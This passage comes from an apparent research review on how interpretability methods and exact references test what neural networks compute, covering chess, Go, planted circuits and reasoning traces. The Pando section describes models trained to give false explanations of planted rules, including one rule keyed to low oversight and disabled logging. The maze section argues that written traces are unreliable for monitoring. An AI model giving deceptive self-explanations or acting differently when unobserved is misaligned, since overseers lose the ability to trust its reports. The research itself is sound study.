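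Cruz assembled 609 puzzles with two roughly equal lines, where the network gives each line's first move a probability of about one half. Patching the third move's square in one line often raised the probability of the first move in the other. This would be expected if the network compares lines by where they lead, but the probabilities must also add up to one, so weakening one of two equal moves strengthens the other. The result is therefore good evidence that the network represents a future move in both lines, but weaker evidence that it compares them. The attention head L12H12 also appeared to carry information within each line separately. Cruz says he can't tell whether any of this is true planning or sophisticated pattern matching.

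### Solutions that later layers override

Leela showed much of the same look-ahead on puzzles it got wrong. Sandmann and colleagues applied the logit lens to the network that Jenner's team had studied. The network rescales its activations after every layer, so the standard lens doesn't fit it. Instead, they kept the rescaling, set the contributions of all later layers to zero, and passed the result through the output stage. This gave a playable set of move probabilities for every layer. In a tournament between the layers, the ratings rose from 993 at layer 5 to 1082 at layer 10, 1670 at layer 13 and 2268 at the end.

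Sandmann and colleagues use the term "forgotten puzzles" for those in which the correct first move was the top choice at some middle layer but not in the final output. They filtered the Lichess set much as Jenner's team had done, and required that the full network give more than 50 percent probability to each of the player's later moves after the earlier moves had been played. This left 8,648 forgotten puzzles, compared with 23,601 that the network solved. About 46 percent of the forgotten puzzles end in checkmate, and roughly half of those are mates in two.

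In one example, the solution is a queen sacrifice on b1. At the second-to-last layer, the sacrifice has a probability of 57 percent and a quiet pawn move to b5 has 9 percent. After the last layer, the pawn move narrowly leads, 36.12 percent to 35.99.

The researchers then repeated the look-ahead experiments on the forgotten puzzles:

| Test | Result on forgotten puzzles |
|---|---|
| Patching the third move's square | Larger effect than 95 percent of patches on random squares, in 85.9 percent of the puzzles tested |
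| Removing the L12H12 link from the third move to the first | Log odds of the correct move fall by more than 1.5 in over 10 percent of puzzles |
| Probe for the third move | Up to 79 percent accuracy, compared with 90 percent on solved puzzles |

The researchers conclude that look-ahead works normally here and that something else decides the move. A further test gives evidence on whether the middle layers found the solution by looking ahead. In the puzzles where patching had detected look-ahead and the correct move led at the second-to-last layer, the move lost its lead in 29.9 percent of cases when they removed the L12H12 link, and in 9.8 percent when they removed all of the head's other links. When they removed both the L12H12 link and the matching link in a second head, the figure rose to 44.4 percent. These figures are lower bounds, since the information can travel by other routes, but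 the direct evidence that look-ahead produced the middle layer's answer covers fewer than half of the cases tested.

In 87.3 percent of forgotten puzzles, the solution involves a sacrifice, and in 68.3 percent the network plays a quiet move instead of the solution. In 63.4 percent, the correct move still leads after the last layer's attention step, so the change happens in that layer's feed-forward step, which processes each square separately.

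The steering experiment that recovered 71.7 percent of these puzzles reduced the weight the network gave to the opponent's threats, starting at layer 13. Sandmann and colleagues chose this setting using a general set of 10,000 puzzles, where steering led the network to solve 519 more puzzles and lose 129. They measured the 71.7 percent on forgotten puzzles outside that set, so they had not fitted the setting to those puzzles.

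With the same setting, the network also solved 34.4 percent of the general puzzles that no layer had solved. So steering does more than uncover answers the network had already found. It also pushes the network towards forcing moves, which are often correct in puzzles. The researchers checked whether this explains the whole effect by measuring how closely each Stockfish concept tracks captures, checks, sacrifices and quiet moves. Concepts that track them closely steered somewhat better, but three of the four safety concepts, including the opponent's threats, worked better than this relationship would predict.

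In 97.0 percent of these puzzles, the network's value output is higher for the position after the correct move than for the position after the network's top-ranked move. This doesn't contradict the network's move ranking, which is computed from the board before either move is played. On that board, the value output gives the player a 21.6 percent chance of winning on average, compared with 75.6 percent after the correct move. The value output usually identifies the win once the correct move is on the board, which is also why Leela with search finds nearly all of these moves.

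On solved puzzles, the value output averages 63.0 percent before any move. The gap between solved and unsolved positions is much wider here than the critic found in composed problems, which supports Jenner's reply that those problems were too hard to be a good test.

Nobody could have identified the forgotten puzzles without the solutions, because it is not unusual for the network's favourite move to change late. In one mate in two that Leela solves, the layers favour queen moves first, then captures, then checks, then a rook move at layer 12. Those moves all lose, and only the final output gives the correct knight sacrifice. A forgotten puzzle can show the same pattern, with one move ahead at layer 12 and another at the end. Since the final output plays far better than any middle layer, a researcher without the solutions would do best to trust it, but in a forgotten puzzle it is wrong.

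The 97.0 percent figure also depends on the Lichess solutions, because it comes from comparing the network's choice with the solution move. In 49 of the puzzles, even the search that produces Leela's training data favoured a different move, and the researchers confirmed with Stockfish that the Lichess solution wins.

Given these results, finding an algorithm in a network's activations, as the earlier look-ahead work did, is not enough to show that the algorithm determines the output. A network that gives a wrong answer may still have computed the right one.

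### Tracing a decision feature by feature

Probes and studies of single attention heads cover only the parts of a network that someone thought to examine. In *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (April 2026), Lin, Jin and colleagues tried to follow the computation through the whole of BT4, a newer and stronger Leela network. For each layer, they trained one stand-in for the attention step and another for the feed-forward step. Each stand-in approximates the original with a large dictionary of features, only a few of which are active on any square. The researchers could then remove one feature at a time and measure how the move probabilities and later features changed.

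Probing starts with a named concept, but these features come without names. Lin and colleagues therefore started with a feature, looked at the squares where it was most active, guessed what it stood for and wrote a rule to check the guess. They counted a feature as active only above 10 percent of its maximum, and used up to 1,000 activations per feature. Precision is the share of the feature's active squares on which the rule holds. Recall is the share of the squares satisfying the rule on which the feature is active.

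| Rule for the active square | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| It holds an enemy knight | 100% | 100% |
| One of the player's pawns can capture an enemy piece there | 97.0% | 86.6% |
| An enemy rook covers it along a rank | 99.3% | 23.8% |
| The player's queen or rook could give check there | 64.5% | 75.2% |
| The enemy queen threatens mate in one there | 67.0% | 10.0% |

A short program can decide each of these rules from the board, so the reference is exact and needs no chess engine. The scores are highest for simple facts about pieces and lower for tactics. Lin and colleagues attribute low recall to rules that are broader than the features. The network may have one feature for some queen threats and other features for the rest, so any one of them would miss most of what the rule covers.

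Low precision is harder to explain away, since it means a feature is active on squares where its supposed meaning doesn't apply. A rule can also be less strict than the feature's description. The researchers describe the feature in the fourth row as marking squares for checkmate, but its rule requires only a check. They also chose these features because they could interpret them, and they report that others remain difficult to interpret.

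For each position, Lin and colleagues found the 100 features with the most influence on each of the network's two favourite moves. On average, the two sets shared 7 percent of their combined features, and under 2 percent when the network clearly preferred one move. The network seems to evaluate each move largely separately, which fits Cruz's finding that L12H12 carries information within a line but not between lines.

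The main example is a position in which White can give checkmate immediately by taking the pawn on h7 with the queen. The network gives this move 28.8 percent, compared with 35.8 percent for a pawn capture on g7 and 26.1 percent for a queen capture on d7. These numbers alone don't reveal an error, because a close choice between good moves would look the same. The rules of chess are enough to establish that the capture on h7 ends the game.

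The mate works because White's bishop on d3 protects the queen on h7 and Black's own knight blocks the rook on f7 from defending that square. Lin and colleagues found features for both facts. Three attention features carry the bishop's control from d3 to h7. Cutting that connection lowered the probability of the mate from 28.8 to 23.4 percent, and a stronger intervention on the same features lowered it to 0.7 percent. Another feature marks squares that an enemy rook covers. When the researchers copied its activation onto h7, as if the rook defended the pawn, the probability fell to 9.3 percent. So the network represented the relevant facts, and they affected the mate's probability in the right direction, but it still gave another move a higher probability.

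Lin and colleagues traced the hesitation to White's pawn on g2, which plays no part in the checkmate. Taking the pawn off the board raised the probability of the mate to 91.7 percent. Leaving the pawn in place but removing the feature that detects it raised the probability to 90.6 percent. They suggest that the pawn makes White's queen on h3 look protected and changes which squares seem open to an attack by Black's rook, and that the network gives these defensive considerations too much weight.

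Tests of the intermediate steps gave much smaller effects. Suppressing the feature for a queen exchange raised the probability of the mate by 3.6 percentage points, and moving the feature for a rook threat from g2 to g7 lowered the probability of the rival pawn capture by 3.2 points. The pawn feature clearly matters a great deal in this position, but the proposed explanation accounts for only a small part of the jump of more than 60 points. Most of the path from the pawn to the missed checkmate is still unknown.

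## Exact references: solved games, known algorithms and planted rules

The puzzle solutions and Stockfish scores in the experiments so far can be wrong. Endgame tables are exact, because a program can work out the result of every position with only a few pieces left.

### How an endgame table works

For king and rook against king, the program lists every legal arrangement of the three pieces, once with each side to move. It first marks the positions where the lone king is in checkmate as lost for that side. It then marks as won every position where the side with the rook can move into one of these. Next, it marks as lost every position where the lone king has legal moves but all of them lead to positions marked as won for the other side. The program repeats the last two steps until they add nothing new. The remaining positions are draws, because the side with the rook can't force checkmate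 from them.

Each mark follows from the rules of chess and from earlier marks, so only a bug can make the table wrong. *Zero-Shot Weight-Space Programming Across a Difficulty-Graded Ladder of Two-Player Games* (Garrido Merchán, 2026) checks for bugs by comparing a newly written table with published figures. The number of legal positions with the rook's side to move (175,168) and the length of the longest forced mate (16 moves) both matched.

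In the same study, the AI model Claude Sonnet 5 wrote a chess network and a separate program to check it, and both wrongly treated it as illegal for the lone king to capture an undefended rook. Checking the network's move in every position did not reveal the mistake, which appeared only when Claude played out whole games.

### How often strong engines go wrong

*Stockfish or Leela Chess Zero?* (Sadmine, Husna and Müller, 2023) used endgame tables to measure both engines' errors. It covered 17 endgames, testing every position in those with three or four pieces and a one percent sample of positions in those with five. A move counted as a mistake if it turned a win into a draw or loss, or a draw into a loss.

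Without search, Stockfish made a mistake in 1.47 percent of won positions and 1.67 percent of drawn ones. For Leela, the figures were 1.32 and 1.07 percent. The rates varied a lot between endgames:

| Pieces besides the kings | Correct result | Stockfish errors | Leela errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Queen against nothing | Win | 0.1% | 0.96% |
| Queen and rook against pawn | Win | 0.26% | 1.14% |
| Rook against rook | Win | 1.63% | 0.23% |
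| Rook against pawn | Win | 3.56% | 1.17% |
| Bishop and knight against pawn | Draw | 7.5% | 3.55% |
| Queen against rook | Draw | 9.6% | 4.6% |

Stockfish tended to do better when one side had an overwhelming advantage, and Leela when the result was less obvious. Sadmine and colleagues then let both engines search up to 400 positions per move in three of the four-piece endgames. Both made far fewer mistakes. Leela still made fewer than Stockfish, though the gap narrowed.

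They also looked at won positions in which the weaker side had a single pawn. A human player would usually capture the pawn if possible, so positions where it is under attack should be easy. This held in rook against pawn, where the pawn was under attack in 29 percent of the positions Stockfish played correctly but only 10 percent of those it got wrong. The pawn was under attack in 3 percent of the positions Leela got wrong. Stockfish showed the opposite pattern in queen and rook against pawn, where the pawn was under attack in 87 percent of the positions it got wrong but only 57.5 percent of those it played correctly.

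These rates show that an engine without search can be a poor source of labels for difficult endgames, even when its overall error rate is under 2 percent. But they are averages over all legal positions, many of which would never come up in a game, so they don't measure how often the engines err in practice. They also don't count moves that keep the win but make no progress towards it.

### Calculating an answer or looking it up

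Garrido Merchán used endgame tables to test networks in which language models had written every weight from the rules of a game, without any training. Each network takes a position and chooses a move in a single pass, without search.

For king and rook against king, Claude Opus 5 built two such networks. One ranks the legal moves by a short list of tactical rules, and it forced checkmate against every possible defence from 8.66 percent of the 175,168 positions. The other contains the endgame table and forced mate from all of them in at most 16 moves.

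A network can store a table by having one unit for each position. The input *x* is a list of *n* zeros and ones, here 192 of them, one for each combination of piece and square. For a stored position *s* that contains *z* zeros, the unit computes

max(0, *x* · (2*s* − 1) + *z* − (*n* − 1))

If the board matches the stored position, the three pieces contribute 3, *z* is 189 and the result is 3 + 189 − 191 = 1. Moving any piece reduces the result to 0. Each unit therefore responds to a single position, and later weights connect that unit to the correct move.

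A researcher who only compared this network's moves with the table would find no errors. The network looks up each move separately, so it carries out 16-move mates without representing any future move. Jenner and colleagues therefore needed evidence from inside Leela to say that it looks ahead.

Two simpler games in the study show the same contrast between networks that both play perfectly. In Nim, players take objects from piles, and whoever takes the last one wins. The player to move is in a losing position if every column contains an even number of ones when the pile sizes are written in binary. The Nim network computes this rule and plays correctly in all 512 positions without storing any of them. Wythoff's game has two piles, and players may also take equal amounts from both. Its winning rule involves the golden ratio, an irrational number that a network of this kind can't represent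 exactly, so the network stores the right answer for 57 of the 64 positions.

Many networks probably fall somewhere between applying rules and looking up stored answers. For Connect Four on a small board, rules alone gave the right result in 99.28 percent of 104,399 positions, and a table of 751 exceptions covered the rest. Comparing moves with the reference can't show which positions are handled by rules and which by the table, because the network that combines them is right everywhere.

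Testing a network on positions outside its table would show whether it only looks up answers. The Wythoff network, for example, has no stored answer for larger piles. To test a trained network this way, the researcher has to keep some positions out of the training data. Nagar and Tan (2026), in *Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?*, did this with small language models that learned tic-tac-toe by reinforcement learning. A program that searched the whole game supplied the best moves. In one version, no rotation or reflection of a test board appeared in training. The models learned about as well as in a version that allowed such overlap, so they were not simply recalling rotated or reflected copies of training boards.

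This result doesn't show what the models computed instead. Probes could already read whose turn it was and how far the game had progressed accurately before training. They were less accurate on strategic situations, such as having to block a win, and training did not improve this. Nagar and Tan then patched activations between 100 pairs of boards with different best moves. At layer 25 of 28, this switched the model's answer to the other board's best move in 66 pairs, compared with 12 when the activations came from an unrelated board. The same patch at layers 13, 17 and 21 changed nothing. So the decision is present late in the network, but the experiment doesn't show how the earlier layers produce it.

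### Reading ladders in Go

Part of a game can have an exact reference even when nobody has solved the whole game. In Go, a short program can work out how a ladder ends. In a ladder, the attacker chases a group of stones diagonally across the board, and each attacking move forces a single reply. The attacker captures the group at the edge unless one of the defender's stones, called a ladder breaker, already stands in the path.

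*Inside the mind of a superhuman Go model* (Du, 2023) studied how Leela Zero, the Go program that Leela Chess Zero was adapted from, judges ladders without search. Du generated 50 pairs of boards, each with one board that had a ladder breaker and one that didn't. On average, the network gave the move that continues the ladder a probability of 39.7 percent without a breaker and 3.4 percent with one. Du then patched activations from the board with the breaker into the run on the other board and measured how much of the difference in log probability each patch reproduced.

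The network has 40 layers with 256 channels each, and a channel holds one number for every point on the board. Patching channel 118 in the first five layers reproduced 79.9 percent of the difference, while the next most important channel reproduced 15.7 percent. Information can travel at most two points per layer in any direction, so on one of the boards the breaker could not have affected the ladder move before about the fourth layer. The network seems to evaluate the ladder almost as early as its architecture allows.

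This leaves little room for the network to play out the ladder move by move. Du did find channels whose activations looked as if they traced the ladder across the board. Those activations alone would have suggested internal search, but the channels had no causal role in the judgment. Du concludes that the network reads ladders with simple heuristics and does not search internally.

Channel 118 also responds to something more general than ladders. When Du moved one stone so that the board no longer contained a ladder, the network preferred different moves, but the channel's activations hardly changed. The 50 pairs didn't reveal this because the channel does separate ladders that work from those that fail. The experiment covered ladders running in one direction, and follow-up work found similar channels for the other directions.

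### Networks with a planted circuit

In all these cases, the reference supplies the right answer, but researchers have to infer the mechanism. They can avoid that inference by putting a known mechanism into a network and testing whether interpretability methods find it.

In *INTERPBENCH*, Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) started with short programs that a tool called Tracr converts directly into transformer weights. The mechanism of a converted network is known, but most of its weights are zero, so it differs greatly from a trained network. They therefore trained new transformers to follow the same mechanisms.

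They matched each working part of the converted network to a part of the new one. During training, they ran both networks on one input while replacing the activations of a matched part with those from a second input, and penalised the new network if its output differed from the original's. This method, a form of activation patching, isn't enough on its own because the new network can do some of the computation in unmatched parts. They therefore patched those parts too and penalised any change in the output.

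Gupta and colleagues then used 16 of these networks to test five methods for finding circuits, the components and connections that carry out a task. ACDC, which tests connections by patching and discards those with little effect, recovered the planted circuits significantly better than two methods that learn which parts can be switched off. Edge attribution patching, which uses gradients to estimate the effect of each connection, did poorly. A version that averages gradients over several steps did about as well as ACDC.

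The poor result for simple gradients may be partly due to how the program was planted. The researchers found that these networks had very small gradients, possibly because training continued until the networks matched the program perfectly on the validation data.

Even the planted circuit is exact only under certain tests. Only the parts inside the circuit mattered when the researchers replaced activations with averages or with values from other inputs, but parts outside it also mattered when they set activations to zero. They acknowledge that the planted circuits may therefore not be entirely accurate, although many researchers consider zeroing activations an unreliable test.

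### Decision rules planted in language models

In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) planted rules in Gemma 2 2B, a small language model. Each of their 720 fine-tuned copies receives ten pieces of information and makes a yes-or-no decision, such as whether to buy a car given its price, colour and mileage. The hidden rule is a decision tree that uses one to four of the ten. In one example, the model answers yes if oversight is low, logging is off and the estimated risk is above 70.

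The researchers also trained some models to explain the true rule behind their decisions, some to give a confident explanation based on unrelated information, and some to give no explanation. GPT-5.1 then saw ten of a trained model's decisions, usually with the output of one interpretability tool, and wrote down its guess at the rule. GPT-4.1 used that guess to predict the trained model's decisions on 90 new cases.

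| Information besides the ten decisions | No explanation training | True explanations | False explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.0% | 73.0% | 75.0% |
| The model's own explanation | 76.4% | 81.8% | 73.1% |
| Relevance patching | 79.7% | 79.4% | 78.7% |
| Gradients | 77.9% | 75.8% | 77.6% |
| Logit lens | 74.6% | 72.8% | 75.5% |
| Sparse autoencoder features | 74.9% | 72.0% | 74.9% |
| Circuit tracing | 73.3% | 70.7% | 75.5% |

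Relevance patching, a refined gradient method, scores how much each piece of information contributed to a decision. Sparse autoencoders break activations down into features from a large dictionary, much like the stand-ins Lin and colleagues used for chess.

When the models had learned to explain themselves truthfully, asking them worked at least as well as any tool that used their activations. When they had learned false explanations, asking did slightly worse than looking at the decisions alone. With a naturally trained model, nobody knows in advance whether its explanations are truthful.

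The other tools made little difference, but the two gradient-based methods helped in all three settings. They helped more with identifying which information the rule used. On a combined measure of precision and recall, relevance patching scored 78.4 percent for models without explanation training, compared with 61.6 percent for the ten decisions alone. The exact thresholds in the rules were harder to recover.

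Zhong and colleagues also examined why most of the tools failed. Whether a piece of information was part of the rule accounted for about 56 percent of the variation in relevance patching's scores, but about 2 percent of the variation in the logit lens's scores. Another 47 percent of the variation in the logit lens's scores depended on which piece of information it was, regardless of the rule. The logit lens mostly picked up what the input contained, only a small part of which affected the model's decision.

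A simple baseline program considers decision trees that fit the ten decisions and predicts by majority vote, without access to activations. It scored 77.1 percent on models without explanation training, close to the result for gradients. However, it has an advantage because it was written with the knowledge that the rule is a decision tree.

Pando provides an exact reference for which information determines the decision, but not for how the network computes that decision. Training rewarded correct outputs, and Zhong and colleagues do not claim that the models contain explicit decision trees.

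### Do the results carry over to natural models?

A method that works on a small planted mechanism may fail on a model whose mechanisms nobody designed. InterpBench's networks are tiny and perform one task each, while a language model performs many. However, Gupta and colleagues found that the weights of their networks resembled those of ordinarily trained ones, and that ACDC's behaviour on ordinary networks was closer to its behaviour on theirs than to its behaviour on networks made directly by Tracr.

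*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) makes a more direct comparison by running circuit-finding methods on one planted network and on ordinary language models, using the same task. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to", the model should answer "Mary". For the planted network, the score measures how well a method ranks true connections above false ones, and 1 is perfect. Nobody knows the true circuits of the ordinary models, so their score measures how far the proposed circuit's output departs from the full model's, and 0 is best.

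| Method | Planted circuit (1 is best) | GPT-2 (0 is best) | Qwen 2.5 (0 is best) | Llama 3.1 (0 is best) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 0.44 | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.74 |
| Patching every connection | 0.28 | 0.02 | 0.49 | Not run |
| Gradients averaged over several inputs | 0.71 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| Information flow routes | 0.71 | 0.42 | 0.69 | 0.83 |

Information flow routes selects connections by how similar the activations at either end are. It matched averaged gradients on the planted circuit, but on Llama 3.1 it did worse than random choice, while averaged gradients scored nearly perfectly. Success on a planted mechanism is therefore weak evidence that a method will work on a natural one.

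Gupta and colleagues and Zhong and colleagues argue that failure is more informative than success, since a method that can't handle an easy planted case is unlikely to handle a harder natural one. But patching every connection did worse than chance on the planted circuit and had the best score on GPT-2. Mueller and colleagues suggest that the method's long running time may partly explain the poor result, because it forced them to use fewer examples. The comparison included only one planted network, so it is hard to tell whether the problem was with the method or the network.

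The same doubt applies to some of the failures in Pando. The sparse autoencoders were trained on the Gemma model before the rules were planted, so their dictionaries may have no feature for a planted rule. A natural model's own rules would already be present when the autoencoders were trained. The gradient methods need no dictionary, which may account for some of their lead.

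## Checking written reasoning with solvers and engines

Checking a model's written reasoning against a reference does not require access to the model's activations. But it is difficult because ordinary prose rarely follows exact rules. Some researchers have therefore trained models to write out the steps of a known algorithm, so that a short program can check whether each step is allowed.

### Replaying an A* search

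A* (pronounced "A star") is a standard algorithm for finding the shortest route through a network of points. Suppose a network has a start S, a goal G, and two points in between, A and B. The distance is 1 between S and A, 2 between S and B, 4 between A and G, and 2 between B and G. The shortest route goes through B and has a length of 4.

For every point *n* that it reaches, A* adds two numbers:

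f(*n*) = g(*n*) + h(*n*)

Here g(*n*) is the lowest cost found so far for a route from the start to *n*, and h(*n*) is an estimate of the remaining cost. In this example, the estimates are 3 for S, 2 for A, 2 for B and 0 for G. The algorithm keeps an open list of points it has reached but not explored, and a closed list of points it has explored. At each step, it moves the open point with the lowest f to the closed list. It then adds that point's neighbours to the open list, or lowers their g if it has found a lower-cost route to them.

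| Step | Open list afterwards, with f | Closed list afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Start | S (0 + 3 = 3) | Empty |
| Close S, create A and B | A (1 + 2 = 3), B (2 + 2 = 4) | S |
| Close A, create G by way of A | B (2 + 2 = 4), G (5 + 0 = 5) | S, A |
| Close B, create G again by way of B | G (4 + 0 = 4) | S, A, B |
| Close G | Empty | S, A, B, G |

The algorithm stops when it closes the goal, then follows the route back from G to B to S. This route is guaranteed to have the lowest total weight because no estimate exceeds the weight of a step plus the estimate at the next point.

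Now suppose that a model writes one of these traces and then gives the route S, B, G:

- **Valid:** close S, create A, create B, close A, create G, close B, create G, close G.
- **Invalid:** close S, create A, close B, create G, close G.

A checker starts with S on the open list and carries out each written step on its own copies of the two lists. Every step of the valid trace succeeds, but the invalid trace fails at "close B" because B is not yet on the open list. Both traces end in the correct route, so a check of the answer alone would accept both.

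In *Beyond Semantics*, Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025) built a checker like this for mazes on a 30 by 30 grid. It also rejects a trace that enters a wall, jumps to a cell that isn't next to the one just closed, closes a cell twice, never closes the goal, or leads to a different route from the one in the answer. It doesn't check whether the search or the route is optimal.

Checking written reasoning against a solver or an engine tests its validity, but gives only indirect evidence of its faithfulness. A valid trace may have had no influence on the model's answer. If the trace is invalid, the model didn't reach its answer by carrying out the written steps correctly, but it may have relied on most of them and made one mistake, or relied on none of them.

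### Correct routes with the wrong search

Valmeekam and colleagues trained transformers with about 380 million parameters from scratch, one on 500,000 mazes without loops and another on 500,000 grids with scattered walls, where loops are possible. Each training example contained a maze, an A* trace and the route.

The model trained on mazes without loops found a correct route in 79.9 percent of new mazes of that kind, and 97.7 percent of those routes had valid traces. For the model trained and tested on scattered walls, the figures were 56.2 and 81.1 percent.

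Validity was lower on mazes that needed a longer search than any in training. In a smaller experiment, 87.9 percent of correct answers had valid traces at the lengths used in training. The share fell to 51.8 percent when the A* trace was 4,000 to 4,500 tokens long (tokens are the units of text a model writes). Each step takes five tokens, so these traces have 800 to 900 steps. A model that made one random error in every thousand steps would write a fully valid trace less than half of the time, so a model that had learned the algorithm quite well could still produce the low figure.

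Occasional slips can't explain what happened when the researchers gave each training maze a trace that belonged to a different maze, while keeping the correct route:

| Trained on | Tested on | Routes only | Correct traces | Swapped traces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No loops | No loops | 10.0% | 79.9% | 83.3% |
| No loops | Long corridors | 0.0% | 54.0% | 52.6% |
| No loops | Caves | 0.1% | 0.0% | 11.7% |
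| Scattered walls | Scattered walls | Not reported | 56.2% | 89.1% |
| Scattered walls | Caves | Not reported | 62.1% | 95.4% |

The models trained on swapped traces wrote no valid traces, yet they solved about as many mazes as the models trained on correct ones, and sometimes far more. Writing a trace helped, since the model trained on routes alone solved only 10.0 percent of the mazes without loops, but the benefit can't have come from a valid search of the maze. When the researchers swapped only some of the traces, accuracy first fell and then recovered as the swapped share grew. They suggest that consistent traces matter more than correct ones.

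Further training with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct answers, raised the accuracy of the model trained on correct traces from 79.9 to 89.6 percent in mazes without loops. The share of its correct answers with valid traces stayed at 97 to 98 percent. After the same training, the model trained on swapped traces reached 99.5 percent accuracy without writing any valid traces.

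On scattered walls, the accuracy of the model with correct traces rose from 56.2 to 89.1 percent, but the share of its correct answers with valid traces fell from 81.1 to 43.4 percent. Out of 1,000 test mazes, the model solved about 456 with a valid trace before this training, 538 halfway through and 387 at the end. The share fell at first because the model solved more mazes with invalid traces, and later also because it stopped writing valid traces for some mazes where it would have done so before.

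Trace length was no better a guide to what the model was doing, though some researchers read a long trace as a sign that the model is working harder. In mazes without loops, the model trained on them wrote longer traces when A* needed more steps, with a rank correlation of 0.98. On scattered walls, which it had not seen in training, the correlation was 0.02. It solved only 5 of 100 open grids with no obstacles, and often kept writing until it ran out of space.

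Valmeekam and colleagues conclude that a trace can help a model without meaning anything to a reader, and that checking a system's answers is safer than monitoring its traces. They do not claim that every trace is meaningless to readers. In the position paper *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!*, Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2026) extend the argument to large reasoning models. They object to the assumption that a user can read a trace as a logical path to the answer. Their objection does not apply to research into how traces help the model itself, or to written commands to outside tools, which have an effect whatever happens inside the model.

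### Does this hold for natural language?

The maze models were trained only on coordinates and costs. A large language model has learned from text in which one sentence is usually relevant to the next, so its written reasoning may be more closely related to its answers than theirs was.

In a preliminary test, Valmeekam and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, an 8-billion-parameter language model already trained on ordinary text. The fine-tuning data was 50,000 mazes without loops, with the A* steps written as English sentences.

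| Fine-tuned on | No loops | Long corridors | Caves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routes only | 99.7% | 78.2% | 61.5% |
| Correct traces | 100.0% | 99.3% | 53.4% |
| Swapped traces | 98.0% | 76.6% | 38.1% |

They consider these results largely consistent with those of the small models, because fine-tuning on swapped traces raised accuracy far above the original model's 1.3 percent. But fine-tuning on routes alone did too, so these irrelevant traces gave no advantage here. Correct traces helped a lot in long corridors. After fine-tuning on correct traces, every correct answer in the loop-free and corridor mazes also had a valid trace, but only 33.7 percent did in caves. The model may have seen maze problems before, which would explain why it needed so little help.

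Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026), including two of the maze researchers, studied school maths in *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*. They used iGSM, a program that generates word problems, such as how many organs the manatees in a salt marsh have. The program stores which quantities each step should use, so a checker can test the inputs as well as the arithmetic. In one problem, two quantities both equal 21, and the checker rejects a step that uses the wrong one even though it gets the right number.

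Small models trained from scratch on valid traces for problems with up to 15 operations sometimes gave correct answers with invalid traces. The traces were invalid for 0.5 percent of correct answers at 15 operations, 7.5 percent at 20 and 31.6 percent at 23. Just over half of the invalid traces at 23 operations had no errors in format or arithmetic, and the mistake appeared only when the trace was compared with the problem. These errors arose even though training neither penalised the written reasoning nor gave the models a reason to hide anything. *Boule or Baguette?* (2026) reports a similar gap between correct answers and valid steps when Lean replays a model's proof attempts.

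On longer maths problems with 15 operations, a model trained on swapped traces answered 19.9 percent correctly, compared with 24.7 percent for a model that wrote no trace and 98.8 percent for one trained on correct traces. But a trace could be useful without being valid. When the researchers scrambled the first 30 percent of the sentences in every training trace, the model still answered 74.9 percent correctly. It may have relied on the readable sentences that followed, or on the names and numbers that remained in the scrambled part.

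Earlier research found that iGSM models compute only the quantities a question needs, and took this as evidence of planning. Puduppully and colleagues tested this by keeping the text of a problem but asking about a different quantity. The share of correct answers whose traces included unneeded quantities rose from 0.4 to 3.7 percent in problems of 20 operations, and from 1.3 to 9.6 percent in larger ones. Nearly all of the extra quantities were ones the original question would have needed, so the models had partly learned which quantities questions usually need. But at least nine out of ten correct answers still included nothing unnecessary, so the test weakens the case for planning without refuting it.

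These results don't measure faithfulness, and the researchers caution against applying them directly to frontier models. A closer measure is to edit a written step and see whether the answer changes, as *Breaking the Chain* (2026) did with several families of language models. On questions about code, the larger Qwen models followed the edits least, apparently because they could work out the answer directly from the code. When the models had to pass their written steps to a tool that computed the answer, the gap almost disappeared. So a more capable model may depend less on its written steps, at least on problems it can solve without them.

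### Recovering a move from its explanation

A program can't check a remark about an active king by replaying it, so Parfenova (2026), in *Do Chess Explanations Reflect Model Decisions?*, tested only whether an explanation contains enough information to identify the move it explains. GPT-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model, chose and explained a move in each of 200 endgame puzzles from Lichess. Parfenova removed the names of moves from the explanations and asked a decoder model to guess each move from the board and the edited explanation.

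When the decoder was another copy of GPT-4.1-mini, its first guess from the explanation matched the writer's move in 38 to 40 percent of cases, depending on the style of the explanation, and the correct move in only 6 to 9 percent.

Other decoders recovered much less. Llama 3.3 70B found the writer's move in about 7 percent of cases and Qwen3 32B in 6 to 10 percent. Parfenova then varied what these two decoders saw in a subset of 50 puzzles:

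| What the decoder saw | Llama found the writer's move | Qwen found the writer's move |
|---|---|---|
| Board only | 4.7% | 0.7% |
| Edited explanation only | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Board and edited explanation | 7.3% | 2.0% |
| Board and an explanation from another puzzle | 0.7% | 1.3% |
| Board and unedited explanation | 68.0% | 73.7% |

The edited explanation improved only slightly on the board alone, and the difference could be chance. With only the board, Llama named a readable move about half the time and Qwen less often, and Parfenova counted the remaining answers as failures. The low scores therefore partly reflect decoders that couldn't do the task. A copy of GPT-4.1-mini has an advantage, since it might choose the same move again from the board without learning anything from the explanation.

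A written explanation can change which moves a model prefers even when the explanation is irrelevant to the position. Parfenova had Qwen2.5-32B assign a probability to every legal move in the 50 puzzles. Given only the board, the model ranked the correct move among its top three in about 40 percent of puzzles. Adding a short explanation from an unrelated puzzle lowered this by 16 percentage points, and adding a longer calculation lowered it by 18.

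Familiar chess vocabulary was not a sign of better moves either. In pawn endings, the decoder recovered the writer's move from 54.8 percent of the explanations that mentioned a typical theme, such as a passed pawn, and from 25.9 percent of the others. The writer's move was correct in 14.0 percent of cases with a typical theme and 11.1 percent of cases without one. In rook endings, moves were slightly worse when the explanation mentioned a typical theme.

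All of the models in this study were well below the frontier. GPT-4.1-mini named a legal move about half of the time and the correct one 8 percent of the time, so its explanations may often have had no sound reasoning to convey. In *Grounded Chess Reasoning in Language Models via Master Distillation* (Tang, Wen and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5 solved 76.7 percent of 900 puzzles. Scores depend heavily on the puzzles, however. When Epoch AI's *Chess Puzzles* (2025) appeared in December 2025, no model had solved as many as 40 percent of its 100 positions, while the two best of five human players solved 75 percent of a sample. Nobody has yet shown whether a decoder would get more information from the explanations of models that play well.

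### False statements in chess commentary

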